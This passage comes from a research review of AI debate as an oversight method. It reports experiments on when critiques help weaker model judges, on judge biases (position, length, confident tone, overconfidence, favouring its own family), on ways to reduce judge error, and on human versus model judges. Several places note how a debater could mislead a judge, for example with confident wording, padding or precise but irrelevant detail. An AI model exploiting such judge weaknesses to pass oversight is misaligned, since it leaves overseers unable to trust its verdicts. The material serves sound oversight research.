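| F1 for wrong solutions | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.385 |

After consultancy, the judge made 23 mistakes, and its F1 was 87% for correct solutions and 67% for wrong ones. Debate raised accuracy by 11 points and macro-F1 by 14, mainly because the judge identified 12 more wrong solutions.

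In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post about the same project, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) answered a commenter who had pointed out that macro-F1 favours judges that approve and reject about equally often, even if they are guessing. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, a judge that approves half at random scores 0.50, while one that approves 90 percent at random scores 0.40. Debate could therefore look better than consultancy only because judges approve fewer solutions after a debate.

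The researchers calculated how large this effect could be for the stronger Qwen pair. The judge approved 79 percent of solutions after debates and 86 percent after consultancies. Judges approving at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of one point. The observed difference was 14 points. For the three pairs that gained, debate raised plain accuracy by 8 to 11 points and balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points.

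### Gains on three pairs out of five

The table lists the debater first in each pair and gives macro-F1 for all four versions. The code problems come from CodeContests+.

| Pair and task | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Debate minus consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash: ARC-AGI-2 | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
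| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5: ARC-AGI-2 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B: code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B: code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B: code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The three successful pairs also beat the solution-only version by 15 to 19 points, so their gains do not depend on consultancy being a weak baseline. For the other two pairs, the experiment could have failed to detect a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

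Advocacy and criticism affected Claude Opus 4.5's verdicts differently. It judged 119 puzzle solutions, 72 right and 47 wrong. When it saw only the solution, it rejected 25 of the right ones and approved 19 of the wrong ones. After the proposer explained and defended the solution, it rejected only 3 right ones but approved 33 wrong ones. After a full debate, it rejected 1 right solution and approved 22 wrong ones. The explanation helped the judge recognise correct solutions but also made wrong ones more convincing, and the critic undid much of that harm.

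The size of the gain on code depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace the program independently. Some judges took this too far. In one debate, the proposer and critic rightly agreed that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it for a bug that a line of the program already prevented.

A simpler prompt raised the Qwen judge's score after consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774 but barely changed its score after debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable for this pair. The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of that judge's verdicts were in an invalid format. The researchers did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions.

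A stronger judge also gains less from debate. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the same code debates in place of the 35B model, debate's benefit over consultancy shrank to 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one, which is not statistically significant. The larger judge could find most of the errors without a critic.

The June 2026 update to the blog post added competition mathematics for the two Qwen pairs and gpt-oss, and reported gains from debate over consultancy on five of eight combinations of pair and task. One of these gains, for gpt-oss on mathematics, arose because consultancy lowered the judge's score. The judge scored 0.750 when given only the solution, 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy, so debate did not improve on giving it no arguments.

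### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

The researchers treated the critic's decision to agree or disagree as a verdict and scored it as they scored the judge's, so that the two could be compared. The critics' scores below are calculated from their published error rates. The last column is the share of the judge's correct verdicts that involved real checking, such as tracing the program on an input or working out the puzzle's rule independently.

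| Pair | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, solution only | Verdicts with checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% → 53% |

Overall ability does not explain why only some judges gained from debate. Qwen3.5-122B solves 74 percent of the code problems and its judge solves 65 percent, a gap of 8.5 points. The gap between the two gpt-oss models is almost the same, at 8.7 points, but only the Qwen judge gained from debate. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that does not explain the difference either.

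In one successful debate, the program had to build a tree with n points, given a required total for the sizes of all its branches. The program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When the judge saw only the solution, it mostly retraced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic explained the minimum, the judge rederived it and made up its own test with three points and a total of 3. The program's check allows this total even though the smallest possible total for three points is 5, so the judge correctly rejected the program.

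The gpt-oss judge wrongly rejected a similar objection. The critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed the right answer. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99 percent confidence.

The figures on checking are less certain than the scores because Claude Opus classified the judges' explanations, and the researchers had not yet compared its classifications with a person's. It classified only a sample of the explanations for the code problems. A fall from 82 to 31 percent is too large to be sampling error, but smaller differences in the table may mean little.

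It is also unclear whether the judge needs to check anything. On the three successful pairs, the judge's score after debate was within about 3 points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict would do about as well. According to the blog post, much of the benefit may come from judges "rubber stamping" the critic. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Solutions that fool a critic are probably harder for a judge too, which would explain part of that drop.

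None of the five pairs combines a superior critic with a judge that fails to check, or a careful judge with an inferior critic, so the experiments can't separate the two conditions. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a well-supported hypothesis within their experiments, "not a law established at scale". A random ranking of the five pairs would put the three successful ones in the top three places one time in ten, and the researchers considered more than one possible ranking. Both puzzle pairs succeeded but only one of the three code pairs did, so the type of task may also matter.

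Each critic also came from the same model family as its judge. The two may share blind spots, so a critic from another developer might find errors that these critics missed. But a judge may follow arguments from a related model more easily.

### One critique gives most of the benefit

The critic's opening statement accounts for nearly all the gain. For the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Dropping those speeches cut the cost of judging a puzzle from $0.49 to $0.13 for the Gemini pair and from $1.55 to $0.76 for Claude Opus.

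More text in favour of a solution does not replace criticism of it. The researchers tried two consultants on the code problems, each writing and defending its own solution without seeing the other's. Using two consultants instead of one made no significant difference for the stronger Qwen pair and lowered the weaker pair's score by 5.6 points. In the double consultancy that nearly matched debate on QuALITY, by contrast, the two consultants defended opposing answers and the judge could compare them.

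Critics also make mistakes, usually by missing a flaw. Across the five pairs, 7 to 20 percent of all critiques endorsed a wrong solution. False objections to correct solutions made up 1 to 2 percent of critiques on the puzzles and 3 to 11 percent on code. A judge can test an invented puzzle rule against several worked examples, but an invented account of what a program does is harder to expose if the judge cannot run the program. One critic left out a step while tracing a correct program and concluded that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace.

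If one critique is enough, the method is quite different from the contest that Irving and colleagues proposed. A commenter on the blog post called it a "scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight research needs to test debaters who are trying to beat each other. The researchers agreed that their version is not adversarial. Their results show that a weak judge can benefit from a stronger model's honest attempt to find errors, but not what happens when the critic gains by misleading the judge.

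### Do the conditions explain the older results?

Elasky and colleagues do not claim to reconcile their findings with earlier ones, because the protocols, tasks and judges differ too much. Still, some of the earlier failures resemble theirs. When GPT-4 or Gemini Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself, the debaters had no obvious advantage over the judge. Claude 2 judged stronger debaters but may have been unable to use their arguments. In the logic puzzles, the judge often overlooked a correct objection, much as the gpt-oss judge did. Debate did not help Qwen3-4B judge code in either of the 2026 studies.

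The comparison fails because a critic that is free to agree with a solution shows the judge its own assessment, and the judge can do well by adopting it. In the older debates, researchers assigned one debater to each answer, so the judge couldn't tell from their positions which answer either model would have chosen. The judge had only the arguments to go on, so a debater could be much better than the judge at recognising right answers and still give it little help.

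Assigning sides to the debaters could also explain why judges sometimes did worse with debate than when they answered directly. One debater always argues for the wrong answer, even on questions the judge would have got right alone. In the newer protocol, a good critic usually agrees with a correct solution and gives the judge no reason to reject it.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. This fits Kenton and colleagues' results, in which the weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters both did worse with debate. It fits the newer results less well, since the Qwen and gpt-oss pairs had almost identical gaps in ability but opposite outcomes. A direct test would be to measure how well the critic and the judge each recognise right answers on their own, then repeat the 2024 tasks with a critic that can choose its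 side.

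## Testing for judge errors and reducing them

Accuracy shows how often a judge is wrong but not why. To find the cause of an error, researchers change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and count how many verdicts change. Khan and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they relabelled quotations. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 come from judges comparing two ordinary texts rather than judging debates, so they are only a rough guide to how a debate judge will behave.

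### Position bias

The standard test shows the judge the same debate twice, with the answers' positions swapped the second time, and counts how often the judge changes its choice of answer. The average score can fail to reveal these reversals. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that a judge that picks opposite answers in the two orders is right exactly once, so it scores 50 percent on those questions whichever position it prefers. If c is the share of questions the judge gets right in both orders and f is the share on which it reverses, its average accuracy is P = c + f/2, so f = 2(P − c).

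In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was a copy with a flaw inserted in its method. Each pair was judged twice, with the order of the proposals swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sounder proposal about 66 percent of the time on average, but it was right in both orders on only 43 percent of the pairs. By the formula, it reversed itself on about 46 percent and chose the flawed proposal in both orders on 11 percent. About two thirds of its wrong verdicts came from pairs it got right in the other order. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 78 percent of the pairs and averaged between 86 and 88 percent, so it reversed itself on roughly 16 to 20 percent. These pairs are harder than usual because the researchers removed those that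 a group of models had solved in both orders.

A judge that reverses its verdict when the order changes may not be guessing, because it can recognise a flaw in one order and overlook or excuse it in the other. When a model was right in only one order, another model checked whether the first model's explanation for the correct choice identified the inserted flaw. Opus 4.6's explanations did so 92 percent of the time. One model treated the exclusion of certain failures from a win rate as a warning sign in one order and as an ideal solution in the other.

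The direction of the bias also varies. In Ebadian and colleagues' test, models that were right only once had usually seen the sound proposal first, so they leaned towards the first position. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that judges comparing summaries leaned towards the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second (273 pairs against 27), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so much less strongly (68 against 38).

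Judges reverse their verdicts more often when the two answers are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. Every judge was much less consistent on the harder set, where a single model wrote all six answers, than on the easier set, where six models of very different ability wrote them.

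*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit by Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026), tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons that includes many superficially appealing wrong answers. The more accurate judges reversed their verdicts less often (the correlation between accuracy and reversals was −0.957), but even the best of them showed some of the bias. Reversal rates can be higher on subjective questions. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges changed 31.4 percent of their verdicts on average, and the most consistent changed 24.4 percent.

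| Judge | Material | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Feng and colleagues, easier / harder set | 7.2% / 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Feng and colleagues, easier / harder set | 14.3% / 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Feng and colleagues, easier / harder set | 22.1% / 57.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | LLMBar | 32.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | LLMBar | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *Tampered ML* | about 46% |
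| Claude Opus 5 | *Tampered ML* | about 16–20% |

The rates are not strictly comparable. Feng and colleagues also count a change from a preference to a tie, and some verdicts would have changed even if the researchers had repeated the question in the same order.

Debates may make position bias worse. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often had a stronger preference for one position after a debate than under other protocols. Randomising the order doesn't correct any individual verdict. Researchers who run both orders can treat a reversal as "undecided" and pass the question to a person or another judge, but this also discards some correct verdicts. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a strategy based on swapping positions lowered the accuracy of three models on LLMBar by 6.5 to 11.1 points, probably because conflicting verdicts no longer counted as correct.

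### Preference for length and a confident tone

Khan and colleagues noticed the preference for length while trying to improve their debaters. Debaters won more often when they revised their arguments in response to criticism, but the revised arguments were also longer, so the researchers could not tell whether they were better. They then ran a tournament in which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the judge, favoured the longer ones. In later experiments the researchers asked for 100 words and rejected any argument under 70 or over 150.

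Varying the word limit doesn't isolate length completely, because a longer argument can also contain more evidence. Yang and colleagues avoided this by adding the same harmless filler to answers. Their measure of the resulting bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

*Judging the Judges* tested whether five judges preferred longer answers only when the extra text was useful. In the first test, the researchers padded an answer with filler. Three judges preferred the longer version, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04) and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12). In the second test, the researchers cut an answer short, and all five judges preferred the complete version 88 to 100 percent of the time. A judge that always penalised length would pass the first test and fail the second. A word limit is therefore safer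 than an instruction to prefer short arguments, as long as the limit leaves enough room for the evidence.

Tone needs a separate test, because a debater can sound certain without using more words. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) rewrites wrong answers in assertive language, such as "It is definitively established that", and correct ones in hesitant language. If the judge's accuracy falls, the judge is responding to the wording. To reduce this bias, the paper proposes either warning the judge about it beforehand or having the judge criticise its own verdict and then decide again.

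### Overconfidence

A calibration curve shows whether a judge's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers group verdicts by the probability the judge gave its chosen answer, then calculate the share of correct verdicts in each group. If a judge gives 90 percent confidence to 100 verdicts and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level.

Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B. The model was overconfident after both debates and consultancies. Its confidence was lower on average when swapping the answers changed its verdict, but it sometimes reversed its verdict with more than 98 percent confidence both times. It was better calibrated on debates in which a person had questioned the debaters, probably because it could infer the person's view from the questions.

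An overconfident judge's probabilities can still be useful if its more confident verdicts are more often correct. Khan and colleagues discarded GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts below various confidence cut-offs and measured its accuracy on the rest. At every cut-off, it was more accurate after debates than after consultancies. After consultancies, even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate, so no cut-off would have made the remaining verdicts reliable.

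Asking the judge to state its confidence in words can be even less informative. In Ebadian and colleagues' experiment, models reported high, medium or low confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence for every pair. The Claude Opus models' confidence varied more between pairs, but it also depended on the order of the proposals. Even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders, they were often less confident when the sound proposal came second. Researchers have to set any confidence cut-off on questions with known answers, using debates of the kind the judge will see.

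### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge may favour text written by itself or by models from the same developer. This is hard to test because the favoured text may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that earlier studies dealt with this by using tasks with checkable answers or adjusting for the quality of each text. Its own method also records the probability the judge assigns to each text, because a judge might prefer familiar wording whoever wrote it.

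*Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than expected. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety in language models, compared the failure rates that several frontier judges assigned to each model and found no strong sign that the judges favoured their own families.

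A judge's preference for its own model family matters little in most debate experiments, because both debaters are copies of one model and benefit or suffer equally, but it can distort tournaments between different models. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, and suspected family preference. Khan and colleagues found that changing the judge altered the ranking of some debaters, but saw no clear tendency for judges to rank their own model higher. One precaution is to use judges from more than one family, including some unrelated to any debater.

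### Mistakes in reasoning

Swapping or shortening arguments won't reveal a judge that reasons badly, because it may make the same mistake each time. Someone has to read the wrong verdicts and look for the step that failed. Kenton and colleagues did this for 12 errors on the logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) and traced 11 to the judge's logic and one to weak arguing by the honest debater.

The 12 errors they examined on TruthfulQA were more varied. Besides the six that involved ambiguous questions, two involved poor arguments for the right answer, and one involved a logical error by the judge. In two more, the judge overlooked part of the question after the dishonest debater drew attention to the rest. The judge needed outside information to settle the last question. Better debaters could have helped with only three of these 24 errors, so on such questions researchers would gain more by improving the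 judge or the questions.

Inserting a known flaw makes the analysis easier to scale up because researchers know exactly which flaw the judge should detect. In *Tampered ML*, the typical proposal was about 1,050 words long and the flaw changed only 2 percent of the text. Ebadian and colleagues then read models' reasoning for choosing the flawed version. Some models chose it because it gave more detail, disclosed a questionable step or followed common practice, even when that feature made the experiment invalid. One response misquoted the original paper, supposedly from memory. A debater could exploit this by giving precise but irrelevant details or appealing to standard practice. The labels are imperfect, however, because reviewers with graduate training in the field judged only an estimated 86 percent of the pairs valid.

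### Repeated votes and worked examples

The simplest way to improve a judge is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. Khan and colleagues did this with GPT-4-Turbo, using a setting that varied its answers and asking it to reason before each verdict. Taking three votes raised its accuracy in judging debates by 4 percentage points, which removed 19 percent of its errors. More than three votes didn't help further. When it judged consultancies, voting lowered its accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

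Voting can lower accuracy because it strengthens whatever verdict the judge tends to give. If the judge picks the right answer to a question with probability p each time, the majority of three votes is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 78 percent when p is 0.7 but only 22 percent when p is 0.3. Voting therefore helps on questions the judge usually gets right, but lowers accuracy on those where a persuasive consultant usually misleads it.

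Voting over a judge's repeated verdicts barely improves accuracy if the judge nearly always gives the same verdict. Yang and colleagues found that three votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3 to 47.5 percent, and five votes raised it to 48.2 percent. The correlation between errors in repeated verdicts was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Their formula allows the judge's chance of being right to vary from question to question. For a judge with 80 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.7, it predicts 80.5 percent accuracy after three votes, compared with 89.6 percent if the votes were independent.

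Worked examples can help judges, as voting does, but less reliably. Khan and colleagues put earlier debates between people in the prompt, each followed by the letter of the correct answer. Two to four examples helped their stronger judges, and GPT-4-Turbo gained about 6 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as they added more. Choosing debates that human judges had got wrong worked no better, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy began to fall when the prompt included more than four of them. Kenton and colleagues tried six examples with other judges and tasks and found no significant improvement. The difference may come from the models, the tasks or the number of examples, so a gain with one judge may not carry over to another.

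A newer or larger model is not always a better judge. On LLMBar, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 46 to 62 percent when Yang and colleagues moved from the 1.7-billion-parameter version to the 4-billion version. But on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the 1.7-billion version scored 77.9 percent and the 32-billion version 76.9 percent. Four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, did not differ significantly from one to the next on any dataset.

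### Training the judge

Fine-tuning changes the judge itself by training it further on examples of the task. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people in Michael and colleagues' study. They removed the human judge's last question from each transcript because it often revealed which answer the judge favoured. In one version, the model learned to output only the letter of the correct answer, and its accuracy rose to about the level of Claude 2.1 without fine-tuning. In the other, it also learned to reproduce the human judge's reasoning, and its accuracy fell. The researchers suspect that imitating people's reasoning kept the model from learning to weigh arguments in a way that suited it. People's explanations may also be incomplete records of how they decided.

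The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* tested whether a trained judge learns to use arguments. Radhakrishnan used two-option QuALITY questions with the story hidden. A debater based on Claude 2 wrote one argument for each answer, without seeing the opposing argument. Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train the debater to convince the judge, while using supervised learning to train the judge to predict the correct answer from the question and the two arguments.

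Radhakrishnan also trained a second judge on the same 1,586 questions and correct answers, but without showing it any arguments. This was to check whether a judge could improve just by learning how QuALITY's writers tend to phrase correct answers. If so, the second judge would improve too. Radhakrishnan tested both judges on another 500 questions.

| Training steps | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
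|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge memorised answers to the training questions, but this did not help it with new ones. The other judge's gain of 4.6 points therefore seems to come from reading the arguments better. If the scores before and after training came from separate samples, the standard error of this gain would be about 2.7 points, too large to rule out chance. The true standard error is probably smaller, because both scores come from the same 500 questions and average over several versions of the debater.

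The experiment doesn't show whether the skill carries over to other tasks. A supervisor would need to train the judge on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks whose answers are unknown. Radhakrishnan proposed testing this by freezing the trained judge and giving it debates on a new task. Kenton and colleagues suggested training judges for debate, which depends on the same kind of transfer.

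Training can also introduce new faults. Feng and colleagues compared six models trained specifically as judges with the general models they came from. On the harder set, five of the six gave inconsistent verdicts 21 to 35 percent less often, but JudgeLRM-3B gave them 10 percent more often, which the researchers attribute to biases in its training data. These figures measure only consistency, so they don't show whether the verdicts were correct.

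### Written reasoning before the verdict

Results differ on whether a judge should write out its reasoning before deciding. Writing it out did not help the judges in Kenton and colleagues' debates, but in *Judging the Judges* it was the best single strategy on LLMBar for Claude (87.0 percent), GPT-4o (76.4 percent) and Llama (70.5 percent).

Part of the explanation is that a debate transcript already contains reasoning, often from stronger models, which a weak judge may replace with worse reasoning of its own. On LLMBar, the judge sees two answers and no arguments about them, so any analysis has to come from the judge.

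Whether reasoning helps a judge also depends on the task. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small judges with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for only a verdict, and again with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. Of the 13 judges that could work both ways, eight did better on mathematics with quick verdicts, often by 2 to 7 points. On general questions, eight did better with reasoning. The largest gain was on WinoGrande, a test of working out who or what a pronoun refers to, where Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4 to 94.6 percent.

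However, the judges in this experiment saw the correct answer. For mathematics, they often only had to check whether two final results matched, and extra reasoning gave them more chances to make a mistake. A debate judge has no correct answer to compare against, so the mathematics result gives little reason to ask it for quick verdicts.

Models trained to reason may also behave differently from models that are just told to. On right-or-wrong verdicts, Phi-4 scored 89.6 percent when it answered quickly and 87.2 percent when asked to reason. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, scored 88.2 percent. The extra training helped much more when the task was to rate whole conversations from 1 to 5, where the rank correlation with larger models' ratings was 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning and 0.21 for Phi-4.

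Even recent reasoning models do not correct all their biases by thinking longer. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b gave slightly more consistent verdicts at higher reasoning settings. Having a judge write its criteria once for each question and reuse them for every pair of answers helped more, reducing inconsistent verdicts by 16.1 percent. In *Tampered ML*, several models wrote longer reasoning when the sound proposal came second, but they also made more mistakes in that order.

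None of these studies gives the same debates to a current reasoning model with its reasoning turned on and off, which would be the most direct test. Elasky and colleagues' findings on judges that check a critic's claims suggest that how the judge uses the extra text may matter more than its length.

### Why a panel of models adds little

A panel of judges should help most if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10 questions. If they all fail on the same 20, the majority is wrong on those 20 too. If they share 15 errors and each makes another five alone, the majority is wrong only on the 15 they share.

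Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority answer of 100 people. To express how much independent information the panel contained, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. With k judges and an average correlation r between their errors, the effective number of votes is

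n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. The first five were already equivalent to 1.96. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member, Qwen3-32B. Kohli estimates that the panel would have reached about 94 percent if the judges' errors had been independent. On three other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but identifying that member requires questions with known answers. Laddha and colleagues found a similar result with small judges. The best of ten three-model panels scored 89.61 percent, 0.06 points above the best single model.

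A unanimous verdict is also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 of Kohli's sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge can be marked wrong for a defensible reading. But the correlation was just as high on a set of preference comparisons with fixed correct answers.

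Judges from different developers still make similar errors. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.389 across model families, not much lower than the roughly 0.44 within them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.603, and removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Giving the more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Panels can still make verdicts more consistent. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, a panel of three weaker models gave 13 percent fewer inconsistent verdicts than its best member on the easier set, but only 4 percent fewer on the harder one.

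Having the judges discuss a case before voting can make their verdicts worse. Laddha and colleagues found that every panel they tested this way was less accurate than its strongest member alone, because a confident but mistaken judge could lead a correct one to change its verdict. Feng and colleagues found that discussion usually made verdicts less consistent. Yang and colleagues measured gains of around 30 points when Qwen3-1.7B discussed cases with a much stronger judge, but their software had recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for A. They had not kept the original responses, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the discussion. They recommend saving every response and reporting how many were unreadable.

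A better panel would need members that fail on different questions. Halving the average correlation to about 0.20 would make Kohli's nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Kohli suggests trying different model architectures, specialised training or panels that include people, but leaves open whether any of these would reduce the correlation that far.

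## Comparing model judges with human judges

Debate may make a language model a better judge without doing the same for a person. Model judges could still be a useful guide to human judges if the protocols ranked in the same order by accuracy for both, even if their levels of accuracy differed. To predict individual human verdicts, a model would also have to respond to the same arguments and make the same mistakes as people. Three studies have tested people and models as judges under the same protocols.

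### Human verdicts on the QuALITY debates

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people for their human trial and kept 21, chosen for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. They used these criteria because a real supervisor would have no answer key to select judges with. The judges worked through 47 questions, each about a different story. They were equally accurate whether they only read the finished transcript or could question the debaters between rounds.

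| Judge | Blind | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The protocols rank in the same order for human and model judges, and debate raised both scores by 28 points over answering blind. But consultancy raised the human score by 18 points and the model's by only 6. A researcher with only the model's results would have correctly picked debate as the better protocol but overestimated its advantage over consultancy, which was 22 points for the model and 10 for people. The human gains are rough estimates, because the blind score comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

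After debates, people were underconfident, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. When the researchers dropped human verdicts given with less than 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the verdicts remained, and 94 percent of those were correct. This implies that about 77 percent of the dropped verdicts were also correct. A confidence cut-off chosen using a model judge would therefore be unsuitable for people.

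Some evidence suggests that model and human judges also differ in which debaters they find persuasive. Khan and colleagues used the Elo system from chess to rate debaters by how often model judges preferred their arguments. Their best GPT-4-Turbo debater scored 141, a Claude 2.1 debater 79 and a GPT-3.5 debater −60, so Claude 2.1 was much closer to GPT-4-Turbo than to GPT-3.5. But when people judged debates in which each model argued against a copy of itself, they were about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and less accurate with both than with GPT-4-Turbo. The evidence is indirect, since the people never saw Claude 2.1 argue against GPT-3.5 and the questions differed from those in the main trial.

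Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 44 percent wanted more than three rounds of debate, but model judges were most accurate after one or two.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

In the QuALITY trial, neither kind of judge could know the story. Carro and colleagues instead studied how debate affects judges who already hold a belief, which may be wrong. They used ten pairs of statements about each of ten little-known developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement is that the government funded exploratory research, then lost interest because such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement. No outside experts checked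 the statements.

Each participant first gave a general belief about the topic, then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal. Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 100 words per turn, and chose between the statements again. The 507 human judgements come from five experiments, and the main debate result is based on 92 people who judged one debate each.

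Before the debate, 38 of the 92 people chose the right statement (41.3 percent), and afterwards 53 did (57.6 percent, p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Random switching would also have raised the score, because more than half of the 92 started out wrong, but then only 13 or 14 of the 23 switches would have been to the right statement. The debates therefore seem to have helped. But the 95 percent interval for the final score runs from about 47 to 68 percent, so people may still have done little better than guessing.

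Most of the gain came from people with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, compared with a rise from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among those with the right belief. In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether the benefit extends to related questions.

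Among 80 other participants, consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Sixteen people switched to the right statement and 18 switched away from it. The final scores after debate and consultancy differ by 9 points with a standard error of about 8, so they do not establish which protocol is better. The pattern of switches is stronger evidence for debate.

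### Why starting accuracy matters

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight models. The table shows the five larger ones, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
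| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
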